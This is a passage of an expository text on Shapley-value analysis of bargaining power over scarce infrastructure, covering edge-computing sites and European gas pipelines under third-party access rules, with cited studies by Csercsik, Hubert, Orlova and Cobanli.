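Delay protects the owner in a similar way. A rival site that takes four years to build is of little use during a three-year contract. The edge-computing models are therefore most plausible where one company owns the only usable sites and permits for new ones are slow or expensive. If a second operator's sites could deliver 80% of the profit, the owner's Shapley value would fall from half of the total to 23%.

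A regulator can remove a pipeline owner's veto without any new construction. Under third-party access, the rule for many pipelines in the European Union, an owner must carry gas for others at a regulated fee. Csercsik, Hubert and colleagues show the effect in *Modelling transfer profits as externalities in a cooperative game-theoretic model* (2019), using a producer, a buyer and a transit country that also uses gas. Supplying the buyer by an expensive direct line saves 10, and supplying it through the transit country saves 58.

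| Shapley value | Producer | Buyer | Transit country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit country can refuse | 33 | 25 | 28 |
| Regulated access, ignoring profit from the fee | 41 | 33 | 12 |
| Regulated access, counting profit from the fee | 39 | 31 | 16 |

The last two rows differ because the regulated fee is higher than the cost of transport. The transit country makes a profit of 12 when the other two use its pipelines, even if it has no agreement with them. Its value alone therefore depends on what the others do, which the usual value function does not allow. Csercsik and colleagues instead list a value for each coalition under every possible grouping of the other players. They then work out which grouping the others would settle on and use the coalition's value under that grouping.

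Hubert and Orlova (2018), in *Network access and market power*, model two steps in opening up the European gas market. Opening the long-distance pipelines has a modest and uneven effect on the players' shares. Opening the local distribution networks has a much larger effect, because the dominant national companies use them to control access to customers. Those companies all lose, while customers and outside producers such as Russia's Gazprom gain. Hubert and Orlova (2012) note in *Competition or Countervailing Power for the European Gas Market* that critics had warned of this, arguing that Europe needed strong national companies to bargain with a few large suppliers.

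The same rules can decide whether anyone builds a bypass. Hubert and Cobanli assumed that Russia would win an exemption from third-party access for the section of South Stream between the Balkans and Central Europe. Without the exemption, Norwegian and Dutch gas could use that section to reach customers in the Balkans who depended on Russia at the time. They found that Russia would lose as much from this competition as it would gain by avoiding Ukraine, so it would have no interest in the project.
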